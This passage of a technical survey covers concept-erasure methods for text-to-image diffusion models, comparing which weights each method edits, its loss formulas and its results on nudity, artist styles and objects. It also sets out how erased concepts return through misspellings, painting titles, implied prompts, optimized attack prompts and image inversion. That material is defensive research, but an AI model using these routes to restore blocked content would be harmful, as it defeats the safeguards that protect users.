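HiRM's training includes no harmless prompts. By contrast, *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) presents DES (Distorting Embedding Space), which trains the encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

Before training, DES chooses a destination for each unsafe prompt. Let $u_i$ be the encoder's output for the unsafe prompt and $n$ its output for "nudity". DES searches all the safe prompts for the one whose vector $s_i^*$ is *least* similar to $u_i$. It then subtracts some of the nudity direction:

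$$t_i=s_i^*-\beta\,\frac{n}{\|n\|} .$$

Ahn and Jung added the subtraction because even the least similar safe vectors still pointed slightly toward "nudity". Moving the vectors too far would produce inputs that the U-Net never received in training, so $\beta$ limits the distance.

Training then combines three losses, all based on cosine similarity. A tilde marks the output of the encoder being trained, and $e_0$ is the original vector for the empty prompt.

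$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}=1-\cos(\tilde u_i,t_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nudity}}=1-\cos(\tilde n,e_0),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=\big[1-\cos(\tilde s_i,s_i)\big]+\Big[1-\cos\!\Big(\tilde s_i+\beta\tfrac{n}{\|n\|},\,s_i\Big)\Big].$$

The unsafe loss moves the embedding of each unsafe prompt to its destination. The nudity loss trains the encoder to give the word "nudity" the same embedding as an empty prompt. If it succeeds completely, there is no difference between the two for guidance to amplify, and the model responds to "nudity" as if the user had typed nothing.

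The safe loss keeps harmless prompts near their original vectors. Ahn and Jung designed its second bracket to restrict a prompt's movement more strongly the less the prompt resembles nudity. But this bracket is zero only when some of the nudity direction is missing from $\tilde s_i$, so it also pushes harmless prompts slightly away from nudity. The total loss weights the safe loss by 0.3 and the other two by 0.7. Training takes 90 seconds.

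The table compares DES with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The counts include feet, bellies and armpits, so they are higher than counts of nudity alone.

| Method | Component changed | Body parts, I2P prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 851 | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 216 | 16.99 | 26.16 |
| ESD | Part of the U-Net | 105 | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 21 | 21.14 | 24.78 |
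| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 404 | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 27 | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | Text encoder | 16 | 15.44 | 25.52 |

DES left 16 body parts, of which only one was a breast and none were genitals or buttocks. Retraining the text encoder doesn't guarantee such a result, since Safe-CLIP also retrains it and left 25 times as many body parts as DES.

DES was also hard to attack. It reduced the average success rate on four collections of attack prompts from 78 percent to 0.5 percent. When Ahn and Jung optimized prompts against each edited model, their strongest attack succeeded 18.3 percent of the time against DES and 19.7 percent against AdvUnlearn. In FLUX.1, where they trained each text encoder separately, the average rate on the four collections fell from 56 percent to 9 percent.

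Covering more kinds of content reduced quality further. Adding 8,931 pairs about violence and illegal acts cut the share of unsafe images across six other categories from 30.1 to 1.9 percent, but FID rose to 19.10 and the CLIP score fell to 24.90.

### How many blocks to train

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who developed AdvUnlearn, also tested how much of the encoder to train. One layer was enough to erase a style or an object. Training only the early layers left nudity recoverable, so they trained the whole encoder for that concept. HiRM trains one block and still removes nearly all nudity from I2P images. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

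In the AdvUnlearn experiment, nudity was recoverable with prompts optimized against the edited model, whereas HiRM's 0.66 percent comes from ordinary I2P prompts. An attack optimized against HiRM brought nudity back for 19 to 23 percent of prompts, so updating one block left nudity recoverable in HiRM too.

That range is close to AdvUnlearn's 19.7 percent in Ahn and Jung's test, but this doesn't show that updating one block works as well as updating twelve. The same type of attack succeeded against the unedited model 96 percent of the time in Ahn and Jung's test and only 78 percent in Lee and colleagues', so the HiRM figures may come from a weaker attack or a stricter detector.

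AdvUnlearn and HiRM also use different objectives. AdvUnlearn applies an ESD-style loss to the U-Net's noise predictions, so the encoder learns only from whatever affects those predictions. HiRM gives every text vector its own target. In HiRM's experiment with target depth, training the same single block left between 0.3 and 13.1 percent nudity, depending on which output the loss compared. A test of how many blocks to train under one loss therefore can't settle how many another loss needs.

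AdvUnlearn also trains its weights to do more than HiRM does. They have to remove the concept for prompts that an attacker keeps changing during training, and preserve the predictions for a set of ordinary prompts. One block may be too small for both, though it is enough for HiRM's single prompt.

To find out, an engineer could train 1, 3, 6 and 12 blocks with each loss, then run a new attack on each edited model, allowing the same computing time for each attack.

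### How failure shows

When an encoder edit goes wrong, the model tends to produce a clean image with the wrong content, because the U-Net is unchanged and still draws from whatever vectors it receives. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, AdvUnlearn's model ignored the word "bathroom" in a harmless prompt. Bathrooms often appear in pictures of undressed people, so the edit may have treated the word as part of the target concept.

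FID can miss this kind of damage, so the CLIP score is more useful for judging encoder edits. After removing nudity, Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-S had almost the same FID (6.96 and 6.75) but different CLIP scores (0.289 and 0.306). DES had a better FID than the unedited model, though its images matched their captions slightly less well.

Prompts that share words with the target are most at risk. When Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower, the CLIP score for Tokyo Tower fell four times as much as the score for a triumphal arch. The two towers also look alike, and both cross-attention methods damaged Tokyo Tower even more, so this example can't separate shared words from shared appearance. Better tests use the same word with an unrelated meaning:

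- For HiRM's nudity terms, try "an exposed brick wall", "bare trees in winter" and "a stripped wooden floor".
- For Van Gogh, try "a white delivery van" and other names that begin with "Van".
- For the Eiffel Tower, try "a water tower" and "a tower of pancakes".

As with closed-form edits, an engineer can choose further test prompts without generating images. They can encode thousands of harmless prompts with both the original and edited encoders, then start testing with the prompts whose vectors changed most. This check should also include the empty prompt.

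## Choosing weights in transformer models that mix text and image tokens

Most of the edits described so far depend on CLIP producing all the text vectors, cross-attention layers bringing those vectors into the image, or both. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, both from 2024, have no cross-attention layers and combine CLIP with a second kind of encoder. Several open models from 2025 don't use CLIP.

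### How a prompt enters these models

A joint-attention transformer puts text tokens and image tokens in one sequence. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, FLUX.1-dev uses 256 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, one for each 2-by-2 square of the latent. Each attention head then computes a table of 1,280 by 1,280 weights from scores that fall into four parts:

$$QK^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{img}}^{\top} & Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{txt}}^{\top}\\[2pt] Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{img}}^{\top} & Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{txt}}^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

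The top row determines what information image tokens receive from the image and from the text, which a U-Net handles in separate self-attention and cross-attention layers. The bottom row, which has no counterpart in a U-Net, lets text tokens receive information from the image and from one another, so every block updates the text vectors before the next block uses them.

The blocks are either dual-stream, with separate projections for text and image tokens, or single-stream, with the same projections for both.

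| Model | Text encoder | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Dual-stream |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | CLIP and T5 | 19 dual-stream, 38 single-stream |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images | Dual-stream |
| FLUX.2-dev (2025) | A Mistral language model with 24 billion weights | Mostly single-stream |
| Z-Image (2025) | Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion weights | Single-stream |
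| HunyuanImage-3.0 (2025) | None; one language model processes text and image tokens | Single-stream |

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *EraseAnything*, describe how FLUX.1-dev uses its two encoders. The T5 tokens join the attention sequence. CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which the model combines with the denoising step and uses for modulation, a rescaling and shifting of the features in every block:

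$$h\ \mapsto\ (1+\gamma)\odot\operatorname{norm}(h)+\beta .$$

The model computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the timestep and the CLIP vector, so CLIP affects every token even though it adds no tokens to the sequence.

### What becomes of each option

| Option in a U-Net | Nearest equivalent in FLUX.1-dev | What the weights act on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit of keys and values | Input projection for the T5 tokens, 12.6 million weights | Text only, the same at every step |
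| Fine-tuning of cross-attention | Text projections in the dual-stream blocks, 717 million weights | Text tokens, which contain image information after the first block |
| Fine-tuning of the rest of the denoiser | Image projections in the dual-stream blocks, and all single-stream blocks | Image tokens, or both kinds |
| Editing the text encoder | CLIP, T5 or both | Text only |

In a U-Net, text influences the image only through cross-attention, and the input projection is the closest equivalent in these transformers. If an edit to it leaves a prompt's projected T5 vectors unchanged, the model generates the same image as before. *Haste Makes Waste?* explains that this is why closed-form methods such as UCE and SPEED edit this projection in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

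Deeper in the network, no such guarantee holds. Leaving out modulation and the output projection, attention changes the vector $h_i$ of text token $i$ to

$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}a_{ij}v_j ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the value vector of token $j$. The last sum depends on the picture and the denoising step, so an engineer can't work out in advance which prompts an edit to a later projection will affect.

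The first sum spreads a concept to other words. Suppose the token "girl" attends to "nude" with a weight of 0.3 in one block and picks up 0.3 units of the concept. If an edit stops image tokens from attending to "nude" in the next block, an image token that attends to "girl" with a weight of 0.5 still receives 0.15 units. T5 also mixes information between the words before the first block.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues fits this account. Setting the attention column of a concept's token to zero removed the concept from simple prompts. But the concept still appeared when the prompt named it twice, even with the columns for both mentions set to zero. It also appeared when the prompt misspelled its name, such as "Nikke" for "Nike". These are individual examples, but they suggest that blocking a word's own token isn't enough to erase the concept.

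### EraseAnything

EraseAnything (ICML 2025) trains a LoRA on the query and key projections for text tokens in the dual-stream blocks of FLUX.1-dev. These projections are called `add_q_proj` and `add_k_proj` in the Diffusers library. The full matrices have 359 million weights, but the LoRA for one concept takes up 3.57 MB.

Changing the text keys alters how strongly other tokens attend to a word, and changing the text queries alters what the word's own token attends to. Gao and colleagues freeze the value projections because they found them too numerically sensitive to train, though many U-Net methods do edit values. The sensitivity may depend on the learning rate, so training the values at a lower rate might still work.

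FLUX is trained on mixtures of a clean latent $u$ and noise $\epsilon$, $x_t=(1-t)u+t\epsilon$, and learns to predict the velocity $v=\epsilon-u$ instead of the noise. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the ESD loss in its usual form, with velocities in place of noise predictions. The equation in the 2024 paper instead subtracts a squared distance, which is a single number, from a velocity vector, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reprints that equation. The *EraseAnything++* version is the better one to implement.

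A second loss works like attention re-steering. It adds up the attention weights in the columns of the concept's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{n\in\text{concept}}A_{:,:,n} .$$

Each column covers text tokens as well as image tokens, so the loss also discourages other words from picking up the concept. At first, the model overfitted to the position of the concept's word in the prompt. Gao and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the words at every training step, which works because FLUX generates much the same image when the prompt is shuffled.

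Training alternates between these two losses and two others that protect the rest of the model. One is the ordinary training loss on six to ten images that the original model generated from a prompt such as "a nude girl", so that the model can still draw a girl. These images also contain the target concept, which may work against the erasure. Fan and colleagues instead keep the velocity predictions unchanged on prompts for concepts that should stay.

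The other protective loss compares attention features. It is meant to make the features of "nude" resemble those of three unrelated words and differ from those of a synonym such as "naked". GPT-4o picks the unrelated words because T5's vectors are a poor guide to the meaning of single words. The three closest matches to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". With $F$ for the features and $\tau$ for a scaling constant, the published formula is

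$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rsc}}=\log\frac{\sum_i\exp(F_{\text{tar}}\cdot F_i/\tau)}{\exp(F_{\text{tar}}\cdot F_{\text{syn}}/\tau)} .$$

Minimizing this expression would make the target more like its synonym, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

The table shows the results for nudity on the I2P prompts, with FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions.

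| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX.1-dev | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| Concept ablation | 344 | 22.66 | 29.05 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |

EraseAnything has the best balance in this comparison, but for consistency Gao and colleagues also made ESD, UCE and MACE change the query and key weights. As a result, UCE no longer edited the value weights it was designed to edit. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well the older methods would do with weights chosen to suit them.

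### Swapping in an edited CLIP encoder

Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM, put their edited CLIP encoder into FLUX.1-dev without further training. They compared it with methods that change the denoiser. For ESD and concept ablation, they trained the same weights as EraseAnything, and for UCE they kept the default settings.

| Method | Component changed | Nudity, attack prompts | Nudity, I2P prompts | CLIP score |
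|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 88% | 4.5% | 0.308 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 41% | 2.9% | 0.307 |
| Concept ablation | Denoiser | 12% | 1.8% | 0.302 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 65% | 3.3% | 0.309 |
| EraseAnything | Denoiser | 29% | 2.6% | 0.305 |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 58% | 4.4% | 0.306 |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 38% | 3.2% | 0.308 |

The swapped encoder more than halved nudity on the attack prompts and left the CLIP score unchanged. It also preserved the layout and background of the original pictures better than ESD, concept ablation and EraseAnything. However, its lead over ESD on the attack prompts is too small to be meaningful. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 95, so the gap is probably three images. On two other sets of attack prompts from the same source, ESD did better than HiRM-R, with 34 and 33 percent compared with 39 and 44 percent.

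On the same attack prompts, HiRM-R left no nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only encoder. In FLUX.1-dev, the edited CLIP encoder can change only the modulation, while the unchanged T5 encoder still puts tokens for "naked" into every attention layer. The drop from 88 to 38 percent shows that modulation matters, but changing it can't stop image tokens from getting information directly from the T5 tokens.

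The CLIP vector that FLUX.1-dev uses comes from the end marker. HiRM trains the vectors at every position, including the end marker, while Diff-QuickFix targets the last token of the concept's name. This difference may be why Diff-QuickFix transferred poorly.

Ahn and Jung's results for DES on FLUX.1 suggest that editing both encoders closes more of the gap. But T5's encoder has about 4.7 billion weights, so training all of it would take about 56 GB of memory for gradients and Adam's averages alone. FLUX.2-dev's encoder would need about 288 GB. As Kim and Qi note, an edited CLIP encoder works only in models that still use CLIP, which excludes Qwen-Image, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image.

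The two comparisons also give different results for the older methods. Concept ablation removed less nudity than EraseAnything in Gao and colleagues' test and more in Lee and colleagues'. On FLUX, methods with the same name can change different weights. UCE removed the most nudity and damaged images badly when it changed queries and keys, but removed little and did almost no damage at its default settings.

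### What the newest methods train

In a single-stream model such as Z-Image, no attention projection acts only on text. *Z-Erase* reports that ordinary fine-tuning turned the images into noise, whichever layers the developers chose, because a change meant for the word also altered every image token. Their solution is to apply a LoRA update $\Delta W$ to text tokens only:

$$H'=HW+S\,H\,\Delta W .$$

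Here $H$ contains all the tokens, and the matrix $S$ keeps the text rows and sets the image rows to zero. The update applies to queries, keys and values. Merging $\Delta W$ into $W$ would also change the image tokens, so the edit has to remain a separate module, which is as easy to delete as the one in Concept Pinpoint Eraser.

The developers then ran older methods on Z-Image, applying the same restriction to all the fine-tuned ones.

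| Method | Exposed body parts, I2P prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Z-Image Turbo | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| ESD-x | 381 | 31.44 | 27.65 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.63 | 31.10 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

Z-Erase combines the ESD loss, the attention loss and a preservation loss. Removing the attention loss increased the number of exposed body parts from 161 to 235, with almost the same image quality. This is better evidence for the attention loss than the original EraseAnything paper provides, because that paper's celebrity tests never remove the attention loss alone.

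Z-Erase and EraseAnything++ also adjust the weight $\lambda$ on the preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ during training. In the version by Fan and colleagues, each step updates it as follows:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \lambda-\beta\Big[\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mathcal{L}_p^{\text{before}}-\mathcal{L}_p^{\text{after}}\big)+\varepsilon\Big]\Big).$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the model's learning rate, $\beta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated damage. If a step raises the preservation loss by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ grows and the next step protects other concepts more. On Z-Image, a smaller $\varepsilon$ preserved more and erased less.

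Other developers have mostly adopted EraseAnything's choice of weights. *Mosaic* (2026) trains one LoRA per concept on the same text queries and keys in dual-stream blocks, citing earlier work. *GEM* acknowledges that the right weights for ESD on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are less established. It varies only the number of training steps for ESD, from 100 for celebrities to 500 for nudity and gore.

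Results for objects do little to settle this choice. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) tested erasing three objects at once from FLUX.1-dev. On average across ten sets of objects, EraseAnything left 21 percent of the erased objects recognizable and kept 55 percent of the others. Concept ablation left 2 percent and kept 61 percent. The paper's own method, which corrects the velocity during generation and changes no weights, left 3 percent and kept 72 percent.

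### Which U-Net lessons carry over

The main training objectives, ESD and concept ablation, still reduce nudity in FLUX and Z-Image, but the results depend heavily on which weights are trained. UCE showed the familiar trade-off of closed-form edits, either leaving much of the nudity in place or badly damaging other images.

The difference between ESD-x and ESD-u may not hold in transformers that mix text and image tokens. In the Z-Image test, both versions could change only how the model processes text tokens, and they performed almost identically. The test therefore can't show whether training the weights that process image tokens in a joint-attention transformer would produce global erasure.

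Evidence on localization is mixed. Z-Erase tested Zarei and colleagues' localization method on Z-Image and found that it had the best balance of all the methods for objects but one of the worst for artists' styles and celebrities.

An engineer using FLUX.1-dev could run the missing comparison by training four versions of the model with the same loss and preserved prompts. Each version would update a different set of weights: the text queries and keys, the text values, the image projections of the dual-stream blocks, or the single-stream blocks. Each version needs its own learning rate, especially the one that updates the values, and each needs prompts that describe the concept without naming it.

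## Whether the erasure reaches prompts not used in training

Developers erase a concept using a short list of phrases, sometimes a single word, but users can type any prompt. Whether an edit affects an unseen prompt depends on the input that the changed weights receive. The vocabulary table receives single tokens, cross-attention receives text vectors, and the rest of the U-Net receives image features.

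The table shows what this predicts, starting with the prompts closest to the training phrases.

| Unseen input | Vocabulary table | Encoder blocks or cross-attention | Rest of the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | No effect if the tokens differ | Mostly works | Works |
| Synonym or paraphrase | No effect | Partly works | Works |
| Title of a work | No effect | Weak | Works |
| Scene that implies the concept | No effect | Weak | Mostly works |
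| Image with an empty prompt | No effect | Little or none | Some effect |

### Misspellings

Kumari and colleagues used the concept-ablation loss to train three sets of weights: the token embeddings in the vocabulary table, the cross-attention keys and values, and the whole U-Net. They erased four characters or animals (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2) and four painters' styles (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and Greg Rutkowski) and generated 200 images of each from ten prompts.

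When the name was spelled correctly in the prompt, training the embeddings worked as well as training cross-attention, or better, and did slightly less damage to related concepts. But small misspellings brought the concept back in the model with edited embeddings, while the cross-attention edit still worked.

This fits the prediction. The tokenizer splits a misspelled name into different fragments, and fine-tuning changes only the embeddings of tokens that appear in the training prompts. The later layers of the text encoder can still map the fragments to a vector close to the one for the correctly spelled name. Cross-attention receives that vector, so an edit to cross-attention still applies.

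The weakness is specific to the vocabulary table. Diff-QuickFix, which edits the text encoder after attention has combined the fragments, also worked for the misspelling "van gog".

### Synonyms, paraphrases and other languages

A cross-attention edit carries over only partly to prompts that use different words for the concept than the training prompts did. When Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-x on descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", about half of the tower images remained for prompts that used its name. They report similar results for the reverse test, in which they erased the name and prompted with paraphrases, but give no figures.

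*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested closer synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". UCE and ESD still erased the target objects well when the prompt used a synonym, but they damaged images generated from synonyms of objects that were supposed to stay. Concept ablation preserved those images better but erased less.

This damage is expected with UCE because it can still move the vectors of words that aren't on its preserved list. Engineers should therefore test synonyms of the concepts they want to keep as well as synonyms of the target. The baseline is also lower for synonyms, since the classifier recognized only 58.5 percent of the unedited model's images for them, compared with 78 percent for the original names.

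To test erasure in other languages, Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per target into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. With the translated prompts, the celebrity appeared in 68.6 percent of the unedited model's images, 12.8 percent after concept ablation, 7.1 percent after ESD and 0.1 percent after UCE. However, celebrities' names are usually spelled the same in all five languages, so this mostly tests whether erasure survives a change in the surrounding words. Objects are a harder case because their translated names may share no tokens with the English ones.

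### Titles of works and scenes that imply the concept

After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced images in that style. Basu and colleagues saw the same failure with Diff-QuickFix, so it can occur whether the edit is to cross-attention or the text encoder.

Erasing the title too worked, but it requires someone to think of every title. Kumari and colleagues also found a more general remedy. Their loss compares the predictions for the target and anchor prompts on noisy pictures of the anchor, in this case ordinary paintings. When they used noisy pictures in Van Gogh's style instead, the edit removed famous paintings without erasing their titles separately. This version did slightly better on styles overall and slightly worse on characters and animals.

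A single work can also be erased without erasing the artist's style. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD on noisy copies of *The Starry Night*. The model stopped reproducing the painting, but Van Gogh's style barely changed. Anyone asking for an artist to be removed should therefore specify whether they mean the style, particular works or both.

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested 11 erasure methods on prompts that imply a concept without naming it. For most targets, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, such as one about a lone oak under a swirling starry night, and Fuchi and Takagi used the ones that made the unedited model produce the target. An image scores zero if it still shows the target. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the unedited model's image, so higher is better. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

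| Method | Van Gogh, named | Van Gogh, implied | Greg Rutkowski, implied | Donald Trump, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| LocoEdit | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ESD | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Concept ablation | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Receler | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Every method appeared to erase Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, but nearly all failed when the prompt only implied it. They did much better with Greg Rutkowski, a living fantasy artist, perhaps because the model doesn't associate his style with famous titles or subjects. Erasing the name may therefore be enough for many living artists, but not for Van Gogh.

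The component alone doesn't explain the results for Donald Trump. UCE and LocoEdit edit cross-attention keys and values and mostly removed him from implied prompts. Concept ablation usually trains the same kind of weights but failed on these prompts. With five images per prompt, only large gaps like this one mean much.

A high score on implied prompts can also come from a broken model. SDD, another fine-tuning method, had the best average for implied styles (0.58) but scored zero for image quality on unrelated prompts. A low score can mean that the erasure failed altogether, as with ESD, which scored zero for cats even when the prompt named them.

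### Nudity that the prompt doesn't mention

Diffusion models often generate nudity when the prompt doesn't name it. According to Fuchi and Takagi, an earlier benchmark found that the prompt "model, an oil painting" produced a nude about 13 percent of the time. Other prompts imply nudity by combining ordinary words, such as "without clothes". An edit aimed at the word "nudity" may miss these prompts because, as Chen and colleagues found, the end markers carry the meaning.

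*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that redirect the prompt's guidance from methods that make the model less likely to produce the concept under any conditions. After redirection, the concept can reappear in other contexts. Making the model less likely to produce it is more robust but can damage more of the nearby concepts.

ESD's results on the I2P prompts show a similar contrast between components. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-x and ESD-u on the word "nudity" at the same strength ($\eta=3$) and measured the share of images that either of two classifiers flagged as inappropriate.

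| I2P category | Unedited | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Hate | 40% | 30% | 19% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 32% | 19% |

For sexual prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of flagged images by about two-thirds and ESD-x by about one-third. Even at $\eta=1$, ESD-u lowered the rate of flagged images to 16 percent, a better result than ESD-x achieved at three times that strength.

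These figures support training outside cross-attention when the prompt doesn't name the concept, but they don't show whether ESD-u's erasure extends to more kinds of prompts or is just stronger overall. ESD-u trains 18 times as many weights at the same learning rate, and the comparison doesn't match the two versions for how strongly they erase nudity when the prompt names it. ESD-u also more than halved the rate for hate, so part of its effect may be a broader change to the model's images.

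The drawback is clearer with styles, where erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also weakens the model's imitations of artists whose work shares features with his. An engineer who wants to stop "starry night" from producing Van Gogh's style can add the title to the training prompts, which should damage those imitations less than switching to ESD-u.

### Image inputs that bypass the text

Many image-editing methods start from a picture instead of random noise. One technique, DDIM inversion, runs the sampler backwards to find a noisy latent that leads to that picture. The user then denoises the latent, with or without a new prompt.

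*M-ErasureBench* used ESD, UCE or Receler to erase ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On ordinary prompts, the target appeared in 96.1 percent of the unedited model's images, 26.5 percent of ESD's, 18.5 percent of UCE's and 15 percent of Receler's. But when the erased model both inverted a picture from the unedited model into noise and denoised it with an empty prompt, the target came back in more than 90 percent of cases for ESD and UCE, which, unlike Receler, don't use adversarial training.

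With an empty prompt, an edit to the rest of the U-Net might seem more promising than one that acts on text. However, the arithmetic of inversion largely cancels any edit, as one step shows. The sampler computes

$$x_{t-1}=a_t x_t+b_t\,\epsilon(x_t),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers and $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the predicted noise. Inversion knows $x_{t-1}$ and needs $x_t$, so it uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ as an approximation:

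$$x_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon(x_{t-1})}{a_t}.$$

Putting this $x_t$ back into the sampler gives

$$x_{t-1}+b_t\big[\epsilon(x_t)-\epsilon(x_{t-1})\big].$$

If the model's predictions barely change between neighbouring steps, the bracket is small and the original picture comes back almost unchanged, whichever weights the engineer edited. The airplane appears because it was in the input, and a model that had never learned to draw airplanes might reproduce it too. The 90 percent figure shows that erasure doesn't stop an image editor from returning the concept, but it is weak evidence that the model could still draw the concept by itself.

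Inverting with the unedited model and denoising with the erased one tests the component better, because the predictions then come from different weights and the edit no longer cancels out. ESD-u should resist this more than ESD-x. *M-ErasureBench* includes this test but doesn't compare the two versions of ESD.

The benchmark also introduces a remedy, IRECE, that works during generation. It uses the unedited model's attention maps to find the part of the latent that shows the target, then replaces that part with fresh noise. IRECE reduced the target's reappearance by up to 40 percent in the hardest image test. Because it needs a copy of the unedited model, it suits a hosted service, but releasing that copy with the edited weights would defeat the purpose of the erasure.

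### Widening the training prompts

Training the same weights on more varied prompts can also extend the erasure to prompts not used in training. For example, using 20 synonyms in TRCE's cross-attention edit made it much harder for attack prompts to produce nudity.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an add-on called Diversified Unlearning. For methods that match noise predictions, it places the target and the anchor in the same context, so the model learns, for example, to treat "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" like "a photo of a man waving".

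Concept ablation already paired prompts this way in 2023, and Kumari and colleagues found that training was slower with 10 or 50 prompts than with 200. The newer work adds this pairing to other methods and measures its effect.

For nudity, Pham and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers with 20 phrases such as "nudity man" and "nudity torso". The table compares this with training on the single word "nudity". The unedited model produced 743 exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits. AP, AGE and ACE are newer fine-tuning methods. UCE used five phrases instead of 20.

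| Method | Body parts on I2P, one word | Body parts on I2P, varied phrases | CLIP score, one word | CLIP score, varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 377 | 212 | 30.82 | 31.06 |
| AP | 355 | 172 | 30.98 | 31.01 |
| AGE | 300 | 244 | 30.99 | 31.00 |
| UCE | 253 | 196 | 31.27 | 29.30 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 | 30.85 | 30.84 |

Varied phrases cut the count by 44 percent for ESD and 52 percent for AP without lowering the CLIP score. ACE did best with the single word and beat every other method by a wide margin, so the training method mattered more here than the phrases.

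The add-on helped UCE less and did more damage. UCE has no noise-prediction loss, so the add-on mixes the target's text vector with those of related phrases, keeping 99.9 percent of the original. It also adds the related phrases to the preserved list, which may account for some of the change. When UCE erased ten celebrities, the add-on lowered the images' resemblance to them from 4.5 to 2.8 on a 100-point scale, but it also lowered the score for other celebrities from 31.4 to 24.4.

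Varied contexts help much less when the prompt leaves out the name. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario with AP, then asked for a short Italian plumber with a red hat, a mustache and blue overalls. A multimodal model rated how closely the images resembled Mario, out of 100. The add-on lowered the score only from 38.1 to 33.8, or by 11 percent. Over all five kinds of test prompt, four of which name Mario, the average fell from 12.7 to 8.6. If each kind had 200 images, the average for prompts with his name must have fallen from about 6.3 to 2.3, or by almost two-thirds.

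This makes sense because every training prompt still contains the target's name. For the erasure to reach descriptions that don't name the target, the training set should include some, as it did in ESD's Eiffel Tower test. When Pham and colleagues erased the actor Henry Cavill with ESD, moderately detailed prompts worked best. The most detailed ones, with a location, lighting and a second person, weakened the erasure, probably because the extra content diluted the training signal. Varying the number of simple prompts from 5 to 50 made little difference.

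The choice of anchor also affects how far the erasure reaches. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) erased ten concepts with the same method and settings, changing only the kind of anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target left more of it behind. Distant, unrelated anchors removed more of the target but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was an anchor from the same category that lacked the target's defining features. The choice of anchor mattered more for broad concepts such as "dog" than for narrow ones such as "corgi".

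Better training prompts can therefore make the choice of component less important, especially when users are likely to type the concept's name or something close to it. When a prompt doesn't mention nudity, the evidence doesn't show whether better training prompts can replace a broader edit. Training on varied phrases reduced ESD's body-part count by 44 percent, and switching from ESD-x to ESD-u reduced the share of flagged images by 48 percent, but the two experiments used different measures. It is also unclear whether Pham and colleagues' single-word versions changed the same weights as their varied-phrase versions, because they contrast their training of cross-attention with earlier work that trained other layers. If the weights differed, the 44 percent includes the effect of switching components.

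## Resistance to prompts built to recover the concept

A synonym or a painting's title in a prompt can accidentally restore an erased concept. An attacker can also use software to search for prompts that restore it. The difficulty of that search depends on which weights the erasure method changed and on what the attacker can see and change.

### What an attacker can change, and what each edit leaves open

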